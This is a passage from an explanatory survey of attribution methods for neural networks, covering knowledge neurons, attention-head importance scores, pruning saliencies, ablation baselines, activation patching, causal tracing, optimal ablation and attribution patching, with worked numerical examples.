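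Shrikumar and colleagues also tried a faster score, the gradient at the actual input times the difference between the neuron's activation and its baseline value. They tested it on a network that classifies handwritten digits, by resetting the 10% of a layer's neurons that had changed most from the baseline. The faster score predicted the effect about as well as conductance did, with an average error of 255 for both in the second layer. It took 14 seconds, compared with 564 seconds for conductance with ten steps. DeepLIFT, with its default settings, was nearly as fast and had an error of 146. Shrikumar and colleagues advised against the faster score in most cases, because it fails where the output levels off. This score is now known as attribution patching.

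### Neurons for single facts

Researchers soon applied integrated gradients to components inside language models too. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) applied them to attention weights, scaling the weights up from zero, and used the scores to decide which heads to remove. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) cited both that paper and integrated gradients as sources for their own score, which they used to look for the MLP neurons behind particular facts in BERT, a language model that fills in blanks in text.

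For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", let P be the probability of the correct answer, and let w̄ be the neuron's actual activation. The neuron's score is

Attr(w) = w̄ × ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα

and Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps. To screen out neurons that respond to grammar or to particular words, they took several differently worded prompts for each fact from PARAREL, a set of templates curated by experts, and kept only the neurons that scored highly on most of them. This left about four neurons per fact. Setting those neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Zeroing neurons chosen for their high activation lowered it by only 1.5%.

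This comparison used a weak baseline, since activation alone was also nearly useless for predicting the effect of a removal in Dhamdhere and colleagues' test. Dai and colleagues did not compare their score with activation times gradient. A fall of 29% also means the model usually kept most of its confidence in the answer without these neurons, so they influence the answer but probably do not hold the whole fact. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) later extended the search to models that handle both images and text.

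If α scales only one neuron, w̄ × ∂P/∂w is the rate at which P changes with α, so the integral is exactly P(w̄) − P(0), the drop in probability from setting that neuron to zero. One extra run of the model would give the same number. The method saves time only when it scales many neurons together, because the same 20 gradients then provide a score for each of them. Dai and colleagues presumably did this, since BERT has 36,864 such neurons and they needed only 13.3 seconds per fact, with nine prompts. The scores then divide up the effect of zeroing the whole group, and a neuron's share can differ from the effect of zeroing it alone.

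### A switch on every attention head

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, studied how many of its attention heads a trained transformer needs. They multiplied each head's output by a mask variable ξ, which is 1 when the head is on and 0 when it is off. Testing each head this way takes a separate run, so they also used a faster gradient-based estimate.

Let L(ξ) be the model's loss, a measure of its errors. Switching the head off changes the loss by L(0) − L(1). A Taylor expansion around ξ = 1 gives

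L(0) = L(1) − L′(1) + ½ L″(c)

for some c between 0 and 1. If the loss is close to a straight line in ξ, the last term is small, and the change is about −L′(1). The rest of the network receives the head's output a as ξa, so the chain rule gives

L′(1) = Σⱼ aⱼ × ∂L/∂aⱼ

The slope at the "on" position is therefore activation times gradient, summed over all the numbers in the head's output. Suppose the output is (2, −1) and the gradient of the loss is (−0.3, 0.1). The slope is −0.6 − 0.1 = −0.7, so switching the head off should raise the loss by about 0.7. One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every head. The formula applies to setting the head's output to zero, and other ways of removing a head need a different one.

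Michel and colleagues took the absolute value of the slope and averaged it over many examples x:

I(h) = average over x of | Σⱼ aⱼ × ∂L/∂aⱼ |

Without the absolute value, examples in which the head raises the loss would cancel those in which it lowers it.

Most heads could be removed individually with little effect. In one 96-head part of a translation model, only eight heads made a statistically significant difference when removed alone, and removing four of those eight improved the translations. When heads were removed cumulatively, starting with the least important, there was no noticeable harm until about 20% of the translation model's heads or 40% of BERT's were gone, after which performance fell sharply. A head that seems useless on its own may be a backup for another and become important once the other is gone, so *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026), which proposes a different gradient-based score,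 recomputes the scores after every removal.

The head-importance score is still in use, but it measures only how much a head matters for the loss, not what the head does. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) points out that two heads with comparable outputs can get similar scores even when they attend to the text in very different ways.

### The same estimate in network pruning

Michel and colleagues compared their formula to earlier work on pruning, which means deleting parts of a network to make it smaller or faster. The idea of a switch goes back at least to *Skeletonization* (Mozer and Smolensky, 1989). *Skeletonization* gave each unit a coefficient, 1 for on and 0 for off, and used the slope of the error where the coefficient is 1 to estimate the effect of removing the unit. Mozer and Smolensky wanted smaller networks that learned better, but also to understand networks, which looked to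 them like "a big pile of goo".

In one test, a small network had four inputs but needed only the first. The weights did not make this clear, since the first three inputs had average weights of 3.15, 1.23 and 0.83. Removing the first input raised the error by 5.36, while removing any of the others hardly changed it. The estimated increase for the first input was only 0.46, which was far too small, but the estimates for the other three were close to zero, so they were still enough to identify the right input.

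Mozer and Smolensky also found that the estimate depends on the error measure. Suppose the correct output is 1, the network gives 0.9, and removing a unit would reduce this to 0. The squared error would rise by 0.99, from 0.01 to 1, but the estimate from its slope is only 0.18, because the squared error is nearly flat close to the correct answer. The absolute error would rise by 0.9, from 0.1 to 1, and the estimate from its slope is exactly 0.9. They therefore trained their networks with the squared error but scored the units with the absolute error. In a network where one unit handled 15 cases and another handled a single exception, scoring with the squared error ranked the exception's unit higher, while scoring with the absolute error ranked the two units correctly.

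Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), dealt with the same flatness by using the second derivative. They scored individual weights, and defined a weight's "saliency" as the change in error from deleting it. At the end of training the error is near a minimum, so its average slope is close to zero and the curvature matters most. For a weight u with second derivative h, their score was

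saliency = ½ h u²

In a handwritten-digit recognition network with about 2,600 parameters, the predicted rise in error stayed close to the actual rise until about 30% of the parameters had been deleted.

Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) used the slope, or gradient, again in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*. They accepted that it averages about zero after training, but pointed out that it is not zero on individual examples. If the slope is +0.4 on one image and −0.4 on another, the mean is 0, but the mean of the absolute values is 0.4. Their score for a channel was the absolute value of activation times gradient, averaged over examples. Michel and colleagues described their score for attention heads as equivalent.

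Molchanov and colleagues tested their score by removing each of the 4,224 channels of a bird classifier in turn. Within a layer, the rank correlation between the score and the actual effect of removal was 0.73, against 0.59 for the second-derivative score and 0.27 for the size of the weights. Across the whole network, the correlation was only 0.14, so they had to rescale the scores layer by layer to compare channels in different layers. The second-derivative score was as good or better on another network, trained on ImageNet, but it was slower to compute.

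They also pruned a network using the exact change in loss from removing each channel. Deleting the channels with the smallest absolute change preserved accuracy better than deleting those whose removal seemed to reduce the loss most. This may help explain why, in Michel and colleagues' work, pruning by the gradient estimate worked better than pruning by the measured effect of removing each head. The estimate used absolute values, while the measured effects apparently kept their signs.

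### Shared techniques and separate origins

Zhang and colleagues extend their comparison of input and component attribution to a third kind, data attribution, which scores the examples that a model learned from. In their view, the three differ mainly in what they score. Part of their comparison, in simplified form, looks like this:

| Technique | Inputs | Training examples | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
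| Removing or changing one item | Occlusion | Retraining without one example | Activation patching |
| Shapley values | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| First-order gradients | Gradient times input | Products of training and test gradients | Attribution patching |
| Following a path | Integrated gradients | TracIn | Attribution path patching |

The first three rows are convincing. In the last row, the word "path" has three meanings, as Zhang and colleagues partly acknowledge. Integrated gradients follow a line from a baseline to the actual input. TracIn follows the model through its training and adds up an example's influence at each step. Path patching follows connections between the network's components. Conductance would be a closer match for integrated gradients, but the table omits it, along with knowledge neurons and the head-importance score.

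These omissions make component attribution look newer than it is. The gradient-based methods in the component column all date from 2023, decades after Mozer and Smolensky used a derivative to estimate the effect of removing a unit. Zhang and colleagues also leave the entry for second derivatives of components empty and suggest it as a direction for research. *Optimal Brain Damage* used second derivatives to score weights in 1990, although weights are not quite what Zhang and colleagues mean by components.

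Zhang and colleagues write that the three kinds of attribution developed largely independently. The table cannot show whether this is true, because researchers who want to know what a part contributes may well think independently of removing it, or of estimating the effect of removing it from a slope. In pruning, for example, Mozer and Smolensky reported that Le Cun had independently developed a similar procedure for connections, and Molchanov and colleagues reported that another group had independently developed a similar score.

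Shared authors and acknowledged sources are better evidence of borrowing. Two of the three researchers who introduced conductance had helped to invent integrated gradients, and Dai and colleagues explicitly based their score on integrated gradients. In both cases, researchers clearly adapted an input attribution method to score components. Michel and colleagues' formula has a documented connection to pruning instead. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* cited integrated gradients and had Yan as a reviewer, but this doesn't establish where its formula came from. It used activation times gradient, which Dhamdhere and colleagues described as already common for scoring hidden units.

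## What to put in place of a removed activation

The head-importance score of Michel and colleagues estimates what happens when an attention head's output is set to zero. Zero was one of several values they could have chosen. Researchers who remove an activation must replace it with some value, because the next layer multiplies every activation by a weight and adds up the results. The score then measures the difference between the actual value and the replacement. Researchers who score inputs have long disagreed about which replacement to use, and those who score neurons and heads now have much the same disagreement.

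### Grey squares, black images and correlated inputs

Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a photograph and treated grey as the absence of an object. But the square adds its own edges to the image, so part of the drop in the model's output may come from the square instead of from what it hides.

Integrated gradients need a whole baseline image, and Sundararajan and colleagues suggested a black image or random noise. Their formula multiplies each pixel's average gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the difference between the pixel and the baseline. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets a score of zero, even if it belongs to a black cat that the network has recognised. With a white baseline, the cat's pixels can receive credit, but white pixels, such as those of a swan, score zero. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) argued in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* that each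 baseline contains an assumption about what it means for an input to be missing, and that a different assumption can change how people interpret the result.

For tabular data, researchers often average the model's output over many possible values of the missing input. SHAP usually works this way, and this led to a dispute over which values to use. The marginal version draws the missing inputs from the whole dataset, while the conditional version draws them only from examples that match the inputs that are present.

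The choice matters when inputs are correlated. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and that half of the examples are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). The models x₁ and 100x₁ − 99x₂ then give the same output on every example. Their Shapley values at (1, 1) are:

| Model | Marginal scores for x₁ and x₂ | Conditional scores for x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| 100x₁ − 99x₂ | 50 and −49.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

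The marginal scores correctly show that the first model ignores x₂. But computing them requires running the models on (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur in the data. The second model's scores are enormous because it outputs 100 and −99 on those inputs. The conditional version uses only inputs that occur in the data, but it gives both models the same scores, and it credits x₂ in the first model, which doesn't use it.

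Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued for the marginal version on the grounds that dropping an input is an intervention, not an observation. This contradicted the theory behind SHAP, though not all of the software, which used marginal averages to approximate conditional ones. Janzing and his co-authors thought it was a mistake to try to improve this approximation, as other researchers had. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland took the opposite position for risk management, because the marginal version produces implausibly large scores for highly correlated inputs. A later proposal keeps the marginal idea but uses only combinations of values that resemble real data.

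*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concluded that the right version depends on whether the scores should describe the model or the data. Someone who wants to know how a network computes its answer is asking about the model. The marginal version suits that question better, but it runs the network on inputs unlike its training data. Most methods for removing activations have the same advantage and drawback.

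### Zero, mean and resampled activations

Suppose the metric is 2a, where a is the activation of one neuron, and that a is 9, 11, 10 and 10 on four prompts. On the prompt where a is 11, the metric is 22. The drop after an ablation depends on the replacement:

| Replacement | New activation | New metric | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| Mean over the four prompts | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Resampled from the prompt with 9 | 9 | 18 | 4 |

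Zero ablation measures everything the neuron contributes, including the 20 units it contributes on an average prompt. Mean ablation measures only how far this prompt departs from the average. Resampling measures the effect of giving the neuron its activation from another prompt, so the result depends on which prompt is chosen. Over all four possible sources, the drops are 4, 0, 2 and 2, which average 2, the same as for mean ablation. The two results agree because the metric is linear in a, but in a real network they usually differ.

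The drops under mean ablation cancel to zero when averaged over the four prompts. An attention head's scores can cancel in the same way if they are averaged without taking absolute values. Researchers often avoid this cancellation by measuring a loss, such as the squared difference between the old and new outputs.

Suppose an activation stays between 9 and 11, and its average value of 10 leads later layers to predict a name as the next word. Zero ablation includes that effect in the activation's score, while mean ablation leaves it out. A researcher can want either measurement. But zero has no special meaning for most activations in a transformer, and later layers that have only received values between 9 and 11 may behave unpredictably when given zero. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that grade other models' answers, offers zero ablation for cases with no matched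 pair of prompts and warns that it takes the model off its normal distribution "by construction". That warning is too strong for a ReLU neuron, which outputs zero whenever its input is negative.

A mean can be just as unnatural as a zero. Suppose an activation is −1 or 1 equally often, and the later layers use only its absolute value. That value is always 1, so the network would work equally well with the activation fixed at either −1 or 1. Mean ablation sets the activation to 0, which never occurs normally, and the absolute value falls to 0. The neuron then looks essential, although the network doesn't use the information in its sign. Resampling would correctly show no effect.

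Another option is to add random noise to the original value. Researchers usually add it to the vectors for certain input tokens and let the effects spread through the network. The noisy value still carries some information about the original, because an 11 with noise added is more likely to end up high than a 9 with noise added. Li and Janson, whose own method comes later in this section, therefore call noise a partial ablation. In a total ablation, such as the three in the table, the replacement does not depend on the prompt.

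### Activation patching, step by step

Resampling becomes more precise when a researcher picks the other prompt deliberately. Activation patching does this with two prompts that differ in one detail. A standard test case is indirect-object identification, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied in 2022 in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers and 144 attention heads. The model has to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, describes the procedure as follows:

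1. Take "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" as the clean prompt. Run the model on it and save all its activations. The right answer is "Mary".
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to". The right answer is now "John". Record the metric, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its saved value from the clean run. Let the rest of the network continue from there.
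4. See how far the metric has moved towards its clean value, then repeat for the next activation.

Researchers usually put the result on a scale from 0 to 1:

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the metric is 3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted prompt and 1.5 after the patch, the effect is (1.5 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 0.75. Each patch requires a separate run of the model, so researchers often use a gradient to estimate the effect in large models.

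Nanda patched the residual stream at each layer and token position. In the early layers, only the patch at the third name, where the two prompts differ, restored the answer "Mary". Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the last token, where the model makes its prediction, without passing through any token in between. This matches the circuit of attention heads that Wang and colleagues found. Some heads detect that a name occurs twice, others pass this information to the last position, and a third group, the name movers, copies the name that was not repeated.

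The patching result alone would not establish that circuit. As Nanda points out, the model could have sent the repeated name itself to the last token and checked for duplicates there, and the result would have looked the same. The experiment also does not show how the model recognises that a name should come next, because a name should come next in both prompts. Small biases can also distort the result. GPT-2 small gives "John" a logit about 1 higher than "Mary" regardless of the sentence, which is a third of the total difference of 3. This bias cancels out only if the experiment also uses the prompts with the names exchanged.

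A different corrupted prompt therefore gives a different experiment. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list several for the clean pattern "John and Mary … John":

| Corrupted names | What patching can locate |
|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | the indirect object's name and its position in the sentence |
| Mary and John … Mary | the name only, since the indirect object still comes second |
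| John and Mary … Alice | the detection of a repeated name |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | everything that depends on the names |

They suggest starting with small changes to find out what each component tracks, then using broad changes to check that a proposed circuit is complete. The same applies to facts. If the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in", an Italian translation helps find where the model represents the language, while "The Louvre is in" helps find where it represents the landmark.

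*reward-lens* takes its pairs from preference data, in which people have marked one of two answers as better. This saves the work of writing matched prompts. But the two answers usually differ in many ways, so a patch that reverses the preference shows less about what the component represents than a patch between prompts that differ only in one name.

### From mediation analysis to causal tracing

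Activation patching and occlusion have different documented origins, although activation patching looks like occlusion applied inside a network and Zhang and colleagues group the two together. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe activation patching as a variant of causal mediation analysis, which they trace to 2001 work by the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

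Mediation analysis separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. A drug might prevent strokes partly by lowering blood pressure and partly in other ways. The indirect effect is how much the risk would change if blood pressure changed as it does under the drug while everything else stayed as it is without the drug. In 2020, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues applied this idea to gender bias in language models, with the prompt in place of the drug and an attention head or neuron in place of blood pressure. They measured the indirect effect by activation patching, which means running the model on one prompt while giving the component the activation it would have on another.

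Geiger, Richardson and Potts, also in 2020, reached a similar experiment by a different route. They swapped activations between runs, a technique now called an interchange intervention. Geiger's later work uses it to test whether part of a network plays the role of a variable in a simple program.

Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022 to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Instead of writing a second prompt, they took one such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and added Gaussian noise to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower", with a standard deviation three times that of ordinary token vectors. This made "Paris" much less likely. They then restored the clean activations a few layers at a time. The probability of "Paris" recovered most when they restored MLP activations in the early-middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

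So it seems that researchers reinvented occlusion, or at least that two fields arrived at the same kind of experiment. Researchers made the connection explicit later, when they ran into side effects. Zhang and Nanda cite Janzing and colleagues, among others, as raising similar concerns about unnatural inputs in earlier work on attribution.

### Restoring an answer and breaking it

The procedure described above, called denoising, copies clean activations into a corrupted run. Noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run to see which ones break the answer. The two methods often find different components.

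The function 3x₁ + x₁x₂, with the point (2, 1) as the clean input and (0, 0) as the corrupted one, already shows a difference. Restoring x₁ alone raises the output from 0 to 6, while breaking x₁ alone lowers it from 8 to 0. Restoring x₂ alone does nothing, while breaking it costs 2 units, because x₂ contributes only when x₁ is present. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the two extreme cases as logic gates:

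| What the output needs | Restoring A alone | Breaking A alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | no effect | answer lost |
| Either A or B | answer restored | no effect |

Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the answer, and noising tests whether it is necessary to keep it. Noising finds all the parts in one pass when they depend on each other, and denoising does when they are redundant. Nanda considers sufficiency much stronger evidence than necessity, but one successful patch does not identify a complete circuit.

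Heimersheim and Nanda show how denoising alone can miss parts of a circuit, using an imaginary one that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring that neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its clean activation already reflects the work of the head and both words. A researcher who only used denoising would find only the neuron, even though breaking the head or either word would also destroy the answer.

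Redundancy is common in real models. When researchers remove a name mover head from GPT-2 small, "backup" heads that were doing little before start to copy the name. In another study, this kind of backup replaced about 70% of the removed component's contribution, so a component that adds 1 to the logit difference would appear to add only 0.3.

### Noise or another name

Zhang and Nanda tested how much the method of corruption changes the findings. They compared Gaussian noise with token replacement, which replaces key words with similar ones, such as "John" with "Mary". For the factual prompts, they built 145 matched pairs, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". With noise, they found the clear peak that Meng and colleagues had reported around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL. The peak was much weaker with token replacement, and across their settings the noise peak was two to five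 times as high. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, token replacement gave sharper results than noise.

The indirect-object task allowed a better check, because Wang and colleagues had already worked out which heads were involved. Noise and token replacement detected different sets of heads, and each missed several. Noise also made one head that detects repeated names seem to harm the model's performance, although earlier evidence showed that it helps.

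Zhang and Nanda then measured the attention of the name movers. On clean prompts, these heads gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. Token replacement kept this pattern but exchanged the two names. With noise, the heads split their attention, giving 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the heads that normally direct the name movers brought the logit difference back to 1.04 after token replacement but only to 0.49 after noise. This suggests that noise had disturbed other parts of the mechanism as well as removing the name. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but it is a good reason to prefer token replacement where a matched prompt exists. Heimersheim and Nanda add that noise only slightly weaker than the original amount sometimes fails to corrupt the prompt, leaving the model able to answer correctly.

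The results also depend on how many layers are restored at once and which tokens are corrupted. Meng and colleagues restored several neighbouring layers together. In Zhang and Nanda's replication, this gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone, so no single layer accounts for the peak. Corrupting the second "John" missed most of the name movers, while changing both names in the first half of the sentence found all three with almost every method.

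The metric can hide components too. GPT-2 small has two heads that work against the right answer. After token replacement, the original answer had a probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. One of the two lowered it by 0.022, which was too little to stand out from the other heads. The logit difference has no such floor, and it revealed both heads. However, Heimersheim and Nanda note that the corrupted model strongly prefers the wrong name, so a patch that merely damages the model can weaken that preference and look like progress towards the right one.

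### One circuit with many scores

Researchers also use ablation to test a whole circuit, by replacing everything outside it and checking whether the circuit still performs the task. Wang and colleagues reported that their indirect-object circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) repeated the test with small changes to the method. Some versions gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%, which means the circuit preferred the wrong name.

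Wang and colleagues replaced the full output of each head outside the circuit with its mean over prompts containing three unrelated names. When Miller and colleagues instead replaced individual connections between components, the scores rose substantially. Replacing activations with resampled ones gave lower scores than replacing them with means, and ablating every token position gave lower scores than ablating only the positions outside the proposed circuit. The version that best matched Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit, which ablated individual connections at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%.

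The score even depended on whether the logit differences were averaged before or after converting to percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit gives 2 on both. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.5 = 80%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Wang and colleagues had averaged first, which gave the lower score. Scores on individual prompts also varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so a good average partly reflects errors that cancel out.

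None of these methods is obviously wrong, and Miller and colleagues found that no two of seven well-known studies had used exactly the same one. They showed that the choice of method affects which circuit counts as correct, using a tiny transformer built from a program so that its workings are known exactly. At each position, the transformer outputs the share of previous characters that are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection belongs in the circuit, but resampling replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection can be left out.

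An earlier study counted the connection as part of the true circuit but tested search methods that used resampling, and the methods seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for the reference circuit and the search, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly. They concluded that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". In the indirect-object task, a researcher should use zero ablation to include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation to take that decision as given. A score therefore has to come with a description of what the circuit was supposed to do, though this doesn't make circuits arbitrary.

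### The best possible constant

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, tried to define one replacement that would suit any task. They argued that replacing an activation can harm a model in two ways. Deletion removes information the model was using, and only this kind of harm shows that the component was important. Spoofing inserts false information, so that the model treats the prompt as a different one or ends up in a confused state it never reached in training.

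To reduce spoofing, they replace the activation with whichever constant does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))

M(x) is the full model's output on prompt x, M(x, a) is its output with the activation fixed at a, and L measures the difference between the two outputs. In the example with the metric 2a, squared error gives a* = 10, the mean, with an average loss of 2, compared with 4 for resampling and 402 for zero ablation. In the example where only the absolute value matters, the best constant is −1 or 1, and the loss is zero, as it should be.

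Li and Janson proved that no total ablation can have a lower average loss than replacing the activation with the best constant. A random replacement that ignores the prompt is a mixture of constants, so its loss is an average of their losses, which cannot be lower than the smallest of them. The best constant also carries no information about the individual prompt, so any extra loss from another total ablation must be due to spoofing.

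In practice this extra loss was large. For the median component on the indirect-object task, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33% of that under mean ablation. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components was also the closest to the ranking from ablation with matched prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for both mean ablation and resampling and 0.59 for zero ablation.

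The choice also affected the conclusions about whole circuits. With the older methods, Wang and colleagues' hand-built circuit looked poor, because search algorithms found circuits that were no larger and had about 85% lower loss. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss. Li and Janson also repeated causal tracing with the best constant in place of noise. For groups of five attention layers at the last token, the largest effect rose from 20.2% to 42.6%, while the average for the apparently unimportant middle layers fell from 7.0% to 1.7%.

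Replacing a component with the best constant still preserves whatever the component contributes equally on every prompt in the task, so this method cannot measure that contribution. The constant may also be a value the network would never produce. Finding it takes training. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and adjusts each constant for up to 1,000 steps. It minimises the model's prediction error on the task data, whereas Li and Janson minimised the difference from the full model's output. These two goals can favour different constants when the full model makes mistakes.

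### Activations that no prompt produces

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, judge gradient estimates against activation patching, which they call the gold-standard causal test. A patch gives the exact effect of one replacement, but that effect may not show how the model works on ordinary prompts, because the patched model may be in a state that no prompt would produce.

Token replacement does not fully solve this problem. Both prompts are natural, but a patched run mixes parts of the two. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves geometrically that replacing some of the numbers in a vector can produce an unnatural activation. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. A patch that takes the first number from (1, 0)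 and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the origin. With enough patches, the same happens for any region that is not a box aligned with the axes.

Grant and colleagues also measured this in trained models for three methods: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping parts of an activation along directions found by training. All three moved the activations away from their natural distribution, even when the model's behaviour changed as intended.

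Sometimes this is harmless. If a patch moves an activation in a direction that the later layers ignore, the output stays the same. In other cases, the patch produces the expected answer through a part of the network that normally plays no role. Grant and colleagues built a small example with four activations, in which class A has the patterns (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). One neuron in the next layer computes

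ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

and outputs 0 for all four patterns. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first pattern of class B gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the neuron now outputs 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. The other two neurons in that layer, which normally identify class A, stay at 0. The network changes its answer from B to A, so the experiment seems to have found what separates the classes, but the change came entirely from a neuron that is inactive on every natural input.

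The side effects may also stay hidden until the context changes. In an extended version of the example, the same patch gives A in most contexts. But when another signal in the network reaches 0.8, the answer becomes a third class, C, even though a signal of that size would not produce C on its own.

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues changed how the third method learns its directions by adding a penalty that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended properties. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing the method's accuracy. On synthetic data, a version that used only the penalty cut the distance between the patched and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions worked better on classes left out of training. An unusual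 pathway may still be active even when the distance is smaller, and Grant and colleagues have no general way to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones. Because testing every context is not feasible, they recommend that researchers report how far their interventions move the activations and repeat the interventions in different contexts.

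## Attribution patching: estimating a replacement from a gradient

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for each activation tested. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, counted 2.7 billion neuron activations in DeepMind's language model Chinchilla 70B on one 1,024-token prompt. Attribution patching estimates the effects of patching all of them from one gradient.

### The formula and its cost

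Suppose a component has activation a in the run that receives the patch and a + d in the run that supplies it. Activation patching measures M(a + d) − M(a), where M is the metric as a function of that one activation. A smooth function is close to a straight line over short distances, so

M(a + d) − M(a) ≈ d × ∂M/∂a

For a vector, such as an attention head's output, the estimate adds up these products over all its numbers.

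Gradient times input is the same formula with a replacement of zero, except for the sign. Setting an activation to zero makes d equal to −a, so the estimate becomes −a × ∂M/∂a. Gradient times input has the opposite sign because it estimates the activation's contribution, which the patch removes. The head-importance score of Michel and colleagues is the absolute value of this product, with the loss as the metric.

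Nanda, who introduced attribution patching, also tried the zero version on attention weights, multiplying each weight by its gradient. This needs no corrupted prompt, so it works on any text, including natural text and multi-step tasks, where matched pairs are much harder to write than for simple templates (*Beyond Patching*, 2026). But without a matched prompt, the scores also include heads that help the model predict that a name comes next, which a comparison between two names would leave out.

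The method takes two forward passes and one backward pass in total. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and the corrupted prompt, saving all the activations, and then computes the gradient of the metric in the run that will receive the patches. Each score then takes only a subtraction, a multiplication and a sum.

Nanda estimated how much compute attribution patching saves on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 25 heads each. On a prompt of 100 tokens, patching every head at every position takes 48 × 25 × 100 = 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four forward passes, or 30,000 times less compute. Nanda called such comparisons somewhat unfair, because a researcher could first patch each head at all positions together and then examine only the important heads.

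The estimates also add up within a layer. An MLP layer's score is the sum of its neurons' scores, and an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores. Scores from different layers can't be added this way. A patch to a head in layer 7 changes what layer 8 receives, so the head's score already includes some effects that pass through layer 8.

### A documented line of descent

Nanda developed attribution patching at Anthropic in February and March 2022, and finished the write-up after leaving the company. In it, Nanda thanks Olah for suggesting gradient-based approximations. Four years earlier, Olah and his co-authors had multiplied hidden activations by their gradients in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. Nanda cites that article as an example of scoring hidden activations as an end in itself, and describes integrated gradients as a favourite method that people normally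 apply to inputs but can easily apply to a model's internals.

This is good evidence that mechanistic interpretability took the idea from attribution research, partly through the same person. Nanda knew of no earlier work that used gradients to approximate the small, controlled changes of activation patching, but the formula was older. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje had tested it on hidden neurons in 2018, using the activation on a baseline input, whereas Nanda used the activation on a second prompt.

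Kramár and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that included Nanda, later credited the first-order estimate to two 2016 pruning papers, one of them by Molchanov and colleagues, as well as to Nanda's write-up. They also listed the formula of Michel and colleagues as similar.

### Where a straight line is a poor guide

The estimate can fail even with a single unit. Suppose the metric is M = 3 × max(0, h − 2), where the activation h is 1 on the corrupted prompt and 4 on the clean one. The metric is then 0 on the corrupted prompt and 6 on the clean prompt.

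| Patch | Gradient at the start | Change in h | Estimate | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean value into corrupted run | 0 | +3 | 0 | +6 |
| Corrupted value into clean run | 3 | −3 | −9 | −6 |

In the first row, the unit is off at the start and the gradient is zero, so the estimate misses the effect completely. In the second row, the gradient is right until h falls to 2, but the estimate wrongly extends the metric's fall beyond that point.

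The first error is more serious in practice. Nanda recommended attribution patching as a quick first search, followed by activation patching to check the components that score highest. Researchers who follow this procedure will discover an exaggerated score when they check it, but they are unlikely ever to check a component that wrongly scores zero.

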